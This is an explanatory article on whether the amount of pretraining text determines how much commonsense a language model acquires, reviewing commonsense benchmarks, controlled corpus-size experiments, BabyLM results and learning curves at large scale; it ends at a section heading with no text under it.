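# Does the amount of training data determine how much commonsense a pretrained language model acquires?

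## What counts as commonsense, and what counts as more data?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it estimates how likely each possible continuation is. It acquires knowledge about the world from the text developers train it on, not from facts they enter by hand. This includes many things people rarely write down, such as that a tipped bottle spills, or that someone who has made a mess will usually want to clean it up. Researchers call this kind of knowledge commonsense.

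Scores on commonsense tests have risen as developers have trained models on more text. It is hard to check whether the additional text taught the models more commonsense, because a model trained on more text usually differs from its predecessors in other ways too, and because both "commonsense" and "more data" can mean several things.

### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Usually, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Some models, such as Google's BERT (2018), learn instead by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Either way, the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Developers track progress with the validation loss, which measures how badly the model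 predicts text held out from training, so a lower loss is better.

A token is a piece of text, either a word or part of a word. In English, four tokens make up very roughly three words. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute.

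A child encounters roughly 100 million words while growing up. The Pythia models, which researchers often use for experiments, processed about 300 billion tokens each, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, processed more than 32 trillion tokens, according to a summary of the *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*. That is a few hundred thousand times as much as a child encounters. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. If we count only those active parameters, the rule of thumb gives about 10<sup>25</sup> operations for its pretraining.

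### What commonsense is, and what it is not

Commonsense is everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that most adults share and seldom state. Douglas Lenat, who led a long project to write such knowledge down by hand, observed that saying it to another person would probably confuse or insult them. One of his examples was that you have to be awake to eat.

*Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) distinguishes commonsense from encyclopedic facts. It counts as commonsense that houses have rooms, but not that the palace of Versailles has 700 of them. Nearly everyone knows the first fact, which is about houses in general, but nobody expects a stranger to know how many rooms one particular building has.

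In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make the distinction more exact by listing eight features that might separate commonsense from what they call referenced knowledge, meaning anything a person could look up. Three trained annotators then labelled 100 questions from each of two commonsense benchmarks. In both benchmarks, two features accounted for much of the difference between the two kinds of knowledge: whether people usually acquire the knowledge from their own experience, and whether it rests on shared belief and observation. On this account, "Mountains are high" is commonsense, and the height of Mount Fuji in metres is referenced knowledge.

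Grammar is also separate from commonsense. "The keys is on the table" breaks a rule of English, while "The keys ate the table" is grammatical but conflicts with what we know about keys. Multi-step reasoning is also outside commonsense, or at least at its edge. *mSCoRe* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, grades questions by whether they can be answered with everyday knowledge or need formal reasoning and special expertise. For example, most people know that ice melts in a warm room, but working out how long a two-kilogram block will last takes physics and several steps of calculation.

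The line between commonsense and other knowledge is not sharp. Do and colleagues count "The weather is warm because it is sunny" as commonsense because the inference is plausible but can fail under other weather conditions. They count the statement that the sun provides heat and light as referenced knowledge because it is a scientific fact. But a small child knows that sunshine is warm and bright before any science lesson, so another annotator could reasonably have put both statements in the same category. This vagueness also affects the tests. Do and colleagues' annotators labeled about 27% of the questions in one popular commonsense benchmark as not concerning commonsense.

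### The tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Seven benchmarks recur in commonsense research. All are multiple choice, so each has a chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing.

The oldest design is the Winograd schema, which *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the model has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing only "big" to "small" reverses the answer, so simple statistics about which words go together should be of little use. Levesque and colleagues therefore expected that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much". By 2019, however, language models had scored around 90% on variants of the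 test.

Those scores led Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues to suspect, in *WinoGrande* (2019), that the questions contained accidental clues. They paid crowd workers to write a much larger set, with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one item, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ has less time to get ready for school. To remove clues, they used the language model RoBERTa to turn each item into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data. They discarded items whose answers the classifiers could usually find from the numbers alone. About 12,000 of the 44,000 items remained, though many of these are not true Winograd schemas, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out. The answers to the official test portion are not public, so researchers generally report results on a validation set of 1,267 items, as *WinoWhat* (2025)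 explains.

In HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, the model reads the start of a scene or a how-to article and picks the most plausible continuation from four. A woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to bathe it; the sensible ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. People wrote the correct endings, which are simply what came next in the original video caption or article. A language model wrote the wrong ones, and a second model selected them:

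1. The generating model produces a large supply of false endings for each opening.
2. On a random part of the data, a classifier based on BERT learns to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. On the remaining part, fresh false endings replace those that the classifier spots easily.
4. The process repeats with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
5. Human workers go through the results and reject false endings that sound realistic.

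The remaining endings look silly to a person, but a 2019 model mistakes them for correct ones. One advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers commonsense about the physical world. For each item, workers wrote a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that fails, using a website of craft instructions for inspiration. In one item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, the working solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the failing one is to blow into a tin can. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two.

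Social IQa concerns people's motives and reactions. In one example (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019, *SocialIQA*), Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model must choose what Alex will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Some of the benchmark's wrong answers are correct answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what happened beforehand, so they read as naturally as the right ones.

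*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) built its questions from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. A worker saw one concept, such as "river", with three others that have the same relation to it ("waterfall", "bridge" and "valley"), and wrote a question that only one of the three would answer. For example, one worker asked where to stand on a river to watch falling water and stay dry, and the answer is "bridge". Each question also has two more wrong options, for a total of five.

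Finally, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* tests cause and effect. In one item, a man broke his toe, and the reader must decide whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. Both alternatives in a COPA item are conceivable and the premise strictly implies neither, as *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012) notes, but people have no trouble choosing.

| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Chance level | Human accuracy |
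|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 273 | 2 | 50% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | about 44,000 | 2 | 50% | 94% |
| HellaSwag | 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| PIQA | about 21,000 | 2 | 50% | 94.9% |
| Social IQa | 37,588 | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 88.9% |
| COPA | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | very high agreement |

Chance levels matter when comparing scores. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on PIQA, where chance is 50%, but half of the way on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%.

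### How a pretrained model takes the test

Most of these benchmarks came with thousands of training questions, and the first published scores come from models that had been trained on them. This extra training, called fine-tuning, makes it harder to tell what a model learned in pretraining. On SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues found that BERT needed more than 16,000 training questions to approach human accuracy, and they concluded that much of what it learned from them was the style of the endings. A zero-shot test, which uses no fine-tuning or worked examples, is a better measure of what a model learned from pretraining alone.

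A model that has only been pretrained does not need to understand that it is taking a test. It can already assign a probability to any piece of text, so the tester inserts each answer in turn and checks which version the model finds most probable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, wrote the rule as follows, for a sentence S of n words:

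Score(S) = (1/n) × [log P(w<sub>1</sub> | context) + … + log P(w<sub>n</sub> | context)]

The context of a word is everything before it for a left-to-right model, and all the other words in the sentence for a model like BERT. Log probabilities are negative, and closer to zero for more probable words. The version with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues scored whole sentences, but many other evaluations score only the answer, given the question.

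Take a COPA item. Someone tipped a bottle, and as a result either "the liquid in the bottle froze" or "the liquid in the bottle poured out". Suppose that a left-to-right model gives the five shared words probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. It then gives "froze" 0.01, "poured" 0.02, and "out" after "poured" 0.4. These numbers are invented for illustration. With natural logarithms, they work out like this:

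| Ending | Shared words | Remaining words | Total | Words | Score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … froze | −5.44 | −4.61 | −10.05 | 6 | −1.67 |
| … poured out | −5.44 | −4.83 | −10.27 | 7 | **−1.47** |

The model gets the item right only because each ending's total is divided by its length. Every extra word makes the total more negative, so the shorter ending would have scored higher on totals alone. Dividing by the number of words removes most of this penalty on longer endings. The tester chooses the scoring rule, though, and the same model can get a different score under a different rule.

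### Four kinds of "more data"

When someone reports that a model improved because it had more data, the claim could refer to any of four changes.

In the simplest sense, "more data" means a larger corpus in which every page is new to the model. Corpus size, in words, tokens or gigabytes, measures this.

A developer can also train on the same text more than once, which raises the number of tokens seen without enlarging the corpus. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on 300 billion tokens. That is slightly less than one pass over the Pile, a public collection of text, but about one and a half passes over a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, which holds 207 billion tokens.

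A third possible meaning of "more data" is more varied text. Ten gigabytes drawn from novels, news, forums and instruction manuals probably touch on more of everyday life than ten gigabytes of novels alone.

Developers tend to increase the number of tokens a model is trained on and its number of parameters together. A large model can learn more from the same text than a small one, so a gain after both increase is due partly to the extra text and partly to the larger model.

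If repeated text works as well as new text, a developer with a limited corpus can train on it for longer instead of collecting more. If commonsense depends on the variety of the text, another trillion tokens of similar web pages may add little.

### Why released models are hard to compare

The easiest way to study the effect of data is to test existing models and see whether those trained on more text do better. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2019 with nine models from five families, on seven commonsense benchmarks. They used one of the benchmarks, on the reasoning behind arguments, in two versions, making eight test sets. No model was given any practice questions.

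| Model | Parameters | Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 110M | 0.8 billion tokens of books | 53.7% |
| GPT2-base | 117M | 40 GB of web pages | 52.0% |
| GPT2-medium | 345M | 40 GB of web pages | 56.4% |
| BERT-base | 117M | 3.3 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia | 56.9% |
| BERT-large | 340M | same as BERT-base | 59.5% |
| XLNet-base | 117M | same as BERT-base | 54.5% |
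| XLNet-large | 340M | 33 billion tokens, mixed sources | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | about 117M | 160 GB, mixed sources | 61.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | about 350M | 160 GB, mixed sources | 67.0% |

Random guessing would average 41.6%, and people averaged 94.5%. RoBERTa, a reworked version of BERT, was trained on by far the most text, and Zhou and colleagues wrote that it did best on every task. In their results, though, XLNet-large beat RoBERTa-large on the original version of the argument test (56.3% against 54.3%). RoBERTa-large scored highest on the other seven, and they took this as evidence that models learn more commonsense from larger training sets.

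The best case for that reading is the comparison of RoBERTa-large with BERT-large, which has the same architecture and is about the same size. RoBERTa-large leads by 7.5 points on average. But besides changing the training text, RoBERTa's developers dropped one of BERT's two training tasks, varied which words they hid, enlarged the vocabulary and processed more text at each training step. Their corpus was also more varied, with news, stories and web pages alongside the books. So at least two of the four kinds of "more data" changed at once, along with improvements to the training recipe, and we can't tell how much of the 7.5 points each contributed.

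Other rows fit the data explanation less well. XLNet-large was trained on ten times as much text as BERT-large but only tied with it. GPT2-base was trained on far more text than GPT and has almost the same number of parameters, but it scored slightly lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT2-base was too small to make use of its corpus. This is plausible, but it would mean that the effect of data depends on model size. BERT-large also beat GPT2-medium with less text, perhaps because it uses the words on both sides of a gap.

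XLNet's results are not enough to separate these factors. XLNet-base scores 2.4 points lower than BERT-base, which was trained on the same text, so XLNet's method may lower scores on these tests, and XLNet-large's larger corpus may have offset this. From base to large, XLNet gained 5.1 points with ten times the text, while BERT gained 2.6 with no added text. The extra text could explain the difference, but RoBERTa gained 5.8 points from base to large with no change in text, so a gain of five points does not require more data.

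The Winograd set has only 273 questions, so a score near 65% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. Some tests may also put BERT at a disadvantage. Bisk and colleagues were not surprised that BERT finished behind both GPT and RoBERTa on PIQA, because they had used BERT to filter out the easy questions. HellaSwag, one of the sets that Zhou and colleagues used, was also filtered using BERT, so some of RoBERTa's lead there might come from the filtering.

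In a further check by Zhou and colleagues, the models' ranking followed corpus size even less closely. They altered questions slightly so that the right answer should change in a predictable way. For instance, a model that scores "People usually like wealth" above "People hardly like wealth" should reverse that order when "like" becomes "hate". They then counted how often a model got both versions right or both wrong. Guessing would give 50%. When a word was substituted, RoBERTa-large was consistent on 44% and BERT-large on 27%, so the model trained on more text did better. When a word was added or deleted, XLNet-large was the most consistent of the nine models, at 36% and 39% respectively, ahead of RoBERTa-large.

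The amount of text may still have mattered in 2019, but finished models are unsuitable for measuring its effect. Companies release a new model when they have improved several things at once, and they have no commercial reason to release one that differs from the last only in corpus size. Researchers who want that comparison have to train the models themselves, keeping the design fixed and changing only the amount of text.

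## What happens when only the size of the corpus is changed?

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models that differed mainly in the amount of training text. It tested three models at each of four corpus sizes: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. It also tested the public RoBERTa-base model, whose corpus it estimated at about 30 billion words, and three untrained models with random parameters. The models learned most of the grammar tested from no more than 100 million words, but performance on the one commonsense probe improved clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

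The twelve models came from an earlier study by the same group, *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They sampled whole Wikipedia articles and whole self-published books in a roughly constant mix, so the smaller corpora contained the same kind of text as the largest. They did 25 training runs with different settings on each of the three smaller corpora and 10 on the largest, and kept the three models per corpus that best predicted held-out text. A run ended early if the validation loss stopped improving.

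### Four tests, and later a fifth

A probe is a test of what a pretrained model encodes. In classifier probing, researchers freeze the model, run sentences through it, and train a small classifier to predict a label from the numbers the model computes for a word or phrase. If the classifier can tell nouns from verbs, for example, those numbers must separate them somehow. Zhang and colleagues used ten such tasks. Nine test syntax and sentence meaning, and the tenth, which uses Winograd-style sentences, tests commonsense. Probing the models with random parameters measures how well the classifier does without pretraining.

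Given enough examples, a classifier may extract information that the model stores in an awkward form. Minimum description length probing therefore also measures how hard the classifier has to work. The researchers divide the labelled examples into portions, train the classifier on the first portion, check how well it predicts the labels in the second, add the second to its training set, and so on. The total cost, in bits, is

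L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(labels of portion i + 1)

Here t<sub>1</sub> is the number of examples in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels after training on the first i portions. If the information is easy to find, the classifier learns to predict the labels after a few examples and the total stays small.

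The third test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so the test needs no classifier, and random guessing would score 50%.

For the fourth test, the researchers fine-tuned every model on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. One was COPA, and the others included answering yes/no questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

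In the version published in 2021, Zhang and colleagues added LAMA, a set of more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements. Most test encyclopedic facts, but one part comes from ConceptNet, the database of everyday concepts behind CommonsenseQA. One item requires the model to complete "You can use ___ to bathe your dog" with "shampoo". The model gets credit only if its most probable answer is the expected word, so "soap" would be marked wrong.

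### The learning curves

To compare tests with different scales, Zhang and colleagues rescaled most scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. They then fitted S-shaped logistic curves to the scores against the logarithm of corpus size. For the 2021 version, they switched to an exponential learning curve:

E(n) = P<sub>∞</sub> − (P<sub>∞</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) × e<sup>−αn<sup>β</sup></sup>

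In this formula, n is the number of words in the corpus, P<sub>0</sub> is the score without pretraining, P<sub>∞</sub> is the score at which the curve flattens out, and α and β set the curve's position and steepness. After n words, a model has made a share of the attainable gain equal to 1 − e<sup>−αn<sup>β</sup></sup>. This share reaches 90% when αn<sup>β</sup> is about 2.3.

The fitted curve averaged over the ten classifier probes passed 90% before 20 million words, and most of the individual curves climbed fastest at around 1 million. Putting those two values into the formula gives a β of about 0.28 and a curve that reaches 97% by 100 million words. This agrees with the finding that most of the probes had almost levelled off by then.

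Syntax came first, with 90% of the gain by about 10 million words. Probes of sentence meaning were still rising slightly after 100 million. The description-length results followed a similar course on most tasks. BLiMP also rose early, though unevenly:

| Words in corpus | Parameters | BLiMP overall | Subject–verb agreement | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45M | 58.6% | 53.2% | 65.8% |
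| 10 million | 125M | 72.0% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| 100 million | 125M | 78.4% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| 1 billion | 125M | 81.8% | 89.5% | 67.0% |
| about 30 billion | 125M | 85.4% | 91.9% | 69.8% |
| People | – | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.6% |

The first four rows are averages over three models. The quantifier items test contrasts like "Nobody ate more than two cookies" against the odd "Nobody ate at least two cookies", and the models learned little about them from any amount of text in this range. So even within grammar, models learn some things only from larger corpora or not at all.

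Results on the SuperGLUE tasks differed from those on the grammar tests. On most of the five tasks, the fitted curve rose fastest beyond 1 billion words, and only one curve showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected further gains from 10 to 100 times more text.

The models trained on 1 million words were smaller than the rest. *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*, the description nyu-mll released with the models, lists 45 million parameters for them and 125 million for all the others. The large jump in grammar between 1 million and 10 million words might therefore be partly due to the larger model. Model size was constant from 10 million words upward, so it can't explain the late rise on the Winograd probe.

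### How good is the evidence about commonsense?

Zhang and colleagues inferred from the Winograd probe that commonsense takes more text to encode than grammar does. That one probe is limited evidence, because its dataset was smaller than the others, its results were noisier, and scores on such tasks can change considerably with the setup. The description-length method could have provided a check, but the researchers found no curve that fitted its Winograd results, probably because the classifiers had failed to learn the task. This also makes the flat stretch below 1 billion words hard to interpret, since the models may have lacked the knowledge or the classifier may have been unable to extract it.

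The ConceptNet results from 2021 are better evidence because they come directly from the model's predictions. The share of blanks filled correctly rose steeply from 100 million words onward, including by more than five percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words. This supports the claim that models learn commonsense later than grammar, but it also puts the start of that learning earlier than the 2020 version of the paper did. Zhang and colleagues first wrote that models could learn relatively little commonsense from fewer than 1 billion words, then in the later version placed most of the improvement in world knowledge and commonsense above 100 million.

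Both results depend heavily on the single model trained on 30 billion words. To balance the fit, Zhang and colleagues counted that model's results as many times as there were models at each other size, but this adds no information. Even with the same amount of training text, the three 100-million-word models differ by up to 3.4 points on BLiMP, as much as the average gain from 100 million to 1 billion words.

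RoBERTa-base also differs from the twelve smaller models in ways unrelated to corpus size. For example, its training data included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. The NYU researchers who trained the smaller models considered the narrower mix of books and Wikipedia "decently representative" of the full one, but did not test this with a commonsense probe.

The other difference is training time. *MosaicBERT* (2023) lists RoBERTa's runs on its full corpus at 300,000 and 500,000 steps, each with 8,192 sequences of 512 tokens, or 1.3 to 2.1 trillion tokens in total. The longest schedule for any of the 1-billion-word models allows at most 31,000 steps of 4,096 sequences, or 65 billion tokens at the same sequence length. RoBERTa-base had about 30 times as much distinct text and processed at least 19 times as many tokens. The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words, where the Winograd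 probe score finally rose, therefore changes three of the four kinds of "more data" at once.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation for the late gains on SuperGLUE. A model may encode a feature early but learn only much later to rely on it. Warstadt and colleagues had tested this by fine-tuning the models on sentences that fitted two rules. In one case, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". They then tested the models on new sentences that fitted only one of the rules, to see which rule the models had learned.

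Models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial rule, even though separate checks showed that most of them could detect the grammatical one. Only RoBERTa-base leaned towards the grammatical rule without help, and it did not do so every time. The others needed a few training sentences that fitted only the grammatical rule. The 1-billion-word models switched when such sentences made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the examples, and the 10-million- and 100-million-word models switched at 0.3% to 1%. The 1-million-word models never fully switched.

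This could account for much of the SuperGLUE curve, because fine-tuning affects which features a model relies on. It explains the ConceptNet results less well, because there the model fills in a blank without fine-tuning. Warstadt and colleagues also found a feature that the smaller models did not seem to encode. Only RoBERTa-base could learn to identify sentences containing a pair of opposites, such as "little" and "big". So the smaller models probably lacked some knowledge of word meanings, and the rest of the delay on SuperGLUE may come from knowledge they had but did not use.

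### One model over the course of its training

Another way to study the order of learning is to test a single model repeatedly while it trains. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa on 205 GB of text (46 billion tokens). They saved 62 copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training. They ran the same probes on each, including BLiMP, LAMA and the zero-shot commonsense tests that Zhou and colleagues assembled in 2019.

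Classifier probes of grammar came within 3% of their best scores in the first 20% of the training run, and BLiMP did so in the first 36%. Most of the tests of facts and commonsense took more than half the run. Fine-tuned benchmarks showed a similar pattern. In two pairs of benchmarks with the same format, the one that demanded more commonsense took longer.

Among the commonsense tests, ConceptNet scores rose slowly and steadily, but scores on Winograd sentences and the argument test fluctuated or even fell. When scores fluctuate, the point at which they near their maximum is partly a matter of luck, so "late" is a less reliable description for Winograd than for ConceptNet.

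The model never acquired some everyday knowledge. Liu and colleagues classed one group of tests as reasoning, but several of its items, such as whether a chicken never, sometimes or always has horns, would count as commonsense under most definitions. The model did best on questions like this one before it had received any training. It did no better than guessing at comparing the sizes of familiar objects.

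The run also partly separates the effect of new text from that of repeated text. The model finished its first pass through the corpus after about 36% of training and made just under three passes in all. Any gains in commonsense scores during the second half therefore came from further training on text the model had already seen, and did not require a larger corpus.

### Three sizes of corpus

Liu and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on three different corpora: 4 GB of Wikipedia, the full 12 GB of Wikipedia, and a 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories. At RoBERTa's ratio of words to gigabytes, these corpora contain roughly 750 million, 2.3 billion and 7 billion words. If each run lasted as long as the main one, the models went through their corpora about 140, 47 and 16 times.

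Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text made little difference to any type of knowledge, even to facts that the test designers had taken from Wikipedia itself. Training on the mixed corpus gave better results than training on either amount of Wikipedia, for every type of knowledge. Liu and colleagues concluded that diversity might matter more than quantity. Their results suggest this but don't prove it, because the mixed corpus was also three times larger than the full Wikipedia, and they did not train a model on 36 GB of text from one source.

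One study compared models trained on 12 GB each of Wikipedia, news and stories. The model trained on stories did worst on most of the commonsense probes, even though researchers often use stories to study commonsense.

### Is it the amount of text or the amount of reading?

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) trained versions of T5, a Google model, on corpora of between about 8 million and 34 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that every model processed the same total, 34 billion tokens, so smaller corpora were repeated more often. A model trained on about 500 million distinct tokens, repeated nearly 70 times, did about as well on SuperGLUE and other tasks as one trained on 34 billion tokens without repetition.

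At first sight, this contradicts the finding that SuperGLUE scores rise fastest above 1 billion words. It looks less contradictory when we list what changed in each comparison:

| Comparison | Distinct text | Tokens seen | Kind of text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 1 billion to 30 billion words | 30 times more | at least 19 times more | news and web pages added | Winograd, ConceptNet and SuperGLUE scores rise |
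| Liu and colleagues, 4 GB to 12 GB | 3 times more | similar | same | little change |
| Liu and colleagues, 12 GB to 36 GB | 3 times more | similar | news and stories added | all types of knowledge improve |
| Raffel and colleagues, 500 million to 34 billion tokens | nearly 70 times more | same | same | little change |

In the two comparisons that varied only the amount of distinct text, scores hardly changed. In the comparisons where scores rose, the text had also become more varied, and in one case the model had trained for much longer. The smallest corpora in the first two comparisons already held several hundred million words. For models of this size, the amount of text may stop being the main limit at around that point, and longer training and more varied text may then help more than extra text of the same kind. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggested from the T5 result that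 the number of distinct tokens might matter less than the number of training steps, "within reasonable limits".

By 2021, Zhang and colleagues were more cautious and listed other differences that might explain the disagreement. T5 has a different architecture and about twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and Raffel and colleagues put a short description of the task in front of each input. SuperGLUE also measures commonsense only roughly. Of the five tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose from it, only COPA is a commonsense benchmark, so two models with the same average could differ in how much they know about everyday life.

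These were small models by today's standards, and a larger one might have gained more from the additional text. Repeating a corpus 70 times may also do more harm at modern scale. Settling the question for models like RoBERTa would require training the same model on 1 billion and on 30 billion words from the same sources, with the number of tokens seen held equal, and testing both versions on ConceptNet, which none of the three groups did.

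### Corpora the size of a childhood

Corpus size is easier to study at small scales because training takes less compute. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, participants train the best model they can on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year. The competition's English tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. In the first year, more than half of the official corpus was speech or scripted dialogue, including film subtitles and parents talking to children, so it was closer to everyday life than Wikipedia is.

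One recent evaluation, EWoK, tests basic world knowledge by changing the context and checking whether the model's judgement of what is plausible changes with it. In an invented example, "Ana lifted the box with one finger" is plausible if the box was empty, but not if it was full of bricks. Guessing would score about 50%.

Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained models with 58 million parameters on 10 million or 37 million words from either the BabyLM corpus or the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Some of the models also learned from the predictions of larger models trained on the same text, and the ranges below include them. COMPS tests whether a model links properties with the right concepts, and chance is also 50%.

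| Corpus | Words | BLiMP (grammar) | EWoK | COMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 10 million | 69.9–71.8% | 50.1–51.0% | 51.7–52.2% |
| BabyLM | 37 million | 74.6–76.3% | 50.9–51.2% | 54.2–54.7% |
| *Britannica* | 10 million | 63.0–64.7% | 49.8–51.0% | 50.6–51.2% |
| *Britannica* | 37 million | 64.7–66.0% | 50.4–50.6% | 53.3–53.4% |

With the BabyLM corpus, grammar scores improved by almost five points while EWoK scores stayed close to chance. Models trained on an encyclopedia, which is full of explicit statements about the world, did no better on EWoK than models trained on transcribed conversation. Each model went through its corpus six times, so a model with a larger corpus also saw more tokens during training, but increasing both did not raise the EWoK score.

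A score at chance, however, may mean either that the model has learned nothing relevant or that it has learned something too weak for the test to detect. The COMPS results favour the second explanation, at least in part. Scores rose by two to three points with the larger corpus in every comparison, so the models were learning a little about which properties go with which things. EWoK may also be less reliable than the grammar tests. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives it a secondary role because it appears to be noisier.

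Competition entries show the same gap between grammar and everyday knowledge. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 2026. They scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, about the same as the 10-million-word models of 2020. This time the rules limited total training text to 100 million words, counting repeats.

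On GlobalPIQA, a test of physical commonsense, the ten models scored between 36% and 41%. Guessing would score 37.5% on average, because about half of the questions have four options and the rest have two. With only 203 questions, guessing would often score a few points above or below that, so even the best model is not clearly better than guessing.

The effect of increasing the corpus to 100 million words is less clear. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) describes models with the same basic design that one team entered in both tracks of the 2025 competition. The average score on the zero-shot tests rose from 29.5 with 10 million words to 36.5 with 100 million, while the average after fine-tuning fell slightly, from 57.4 to 56.7. The zero-shot average combines grammar with several other abilities, so the increase may not reflect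 any gain in world knowledge. Vaira and colleagues' EWoK comparison stops at 37 million words, well short of the 100 million at which ConceptNet scores began to climb steeply in the earlier RoBERTa experiments.

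## Do scores keep rising at trillions of tokens, and how much is due to model size?

The RoBERTa models in the controlled experiments had at most 125 million parameters, and most were trained on a billion words or fewer. Developers now train models with billions of parameters on trillions of tokens. Few research groups can afford to train a separate model at this scale for each corpus size. Much of the evidence therefore comes from checkpoints saved during a single training run. If the run never repeats text, each checkpoint has been trained on more distinct text than the one before, while the number of parameters and the mix of sources stay the same.

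### Five models up to 500 billion tokens

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether changing the usual next-token objective prepares a model better for later training. Most of its runs use altered objectives, but each of the five model sizes also has a control run with the standard objective, and these control runs give ordinary learning curves. Every model was trained on a 500-billion-token corpus of mainly general knowledge, and the paper reports scores after 125, 250, 375 and 500 billion tokens.

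Two of the models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, are dense, which means that they use all their parameters for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models. Like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The smallest of them, 5B-A0.3B, has 5 billion parameters and uses about 300 million at a time. Its control run went as follows:

| Benchmark | Chance level | 125B tokens | 250B tokens | 500B tokens | First doubling | Second doubling |
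|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 48.5% | 54.6% | 57.4% | +6.1 | +2.8 |
| PIQA | 50% | 71.3% | 73.2% | 74.8% | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 41.3% | 42.3% | 42.7% | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 56.2% | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 18.7% | 22.9% | 35.4% | +4.3 | +12.5 |

HellaSwag has the most questions and gives the clearest curve. The second doubling added less than the first at all five model sizes. It also took twice as much text, so the gain per 100 billion tokens fell even more sharply, from 4.9 points to 1.1.

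The WinoGrande curve is harder to interpret. At 125 billion tokens the model still scored at about chance, and with only 1,267 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost three points. The two gains could therefore be quite different in reality.

The runs with altered objectives roughly show how much scores vary for reasons other than the amount of text. All five versions of 5B-A0.3B scored within a point of each other on HellaSwag and on PIQA, but they ranged from 30.3% to 38.6% on CommonsenseQA.

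Wu and colleagues then trained some of the models on another 100 billion tokens, with more text that involves reasoning, while gradually reducing the size of parameter updates. The 4-billion-parameter control model's average on six commonsense tests rose by less than a point, from 55.3% to 56.1%. But the model was still learning a good deal, since the share of grade-school maths problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 71% to 93%.

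### Did the models suddenly learn commonsense?

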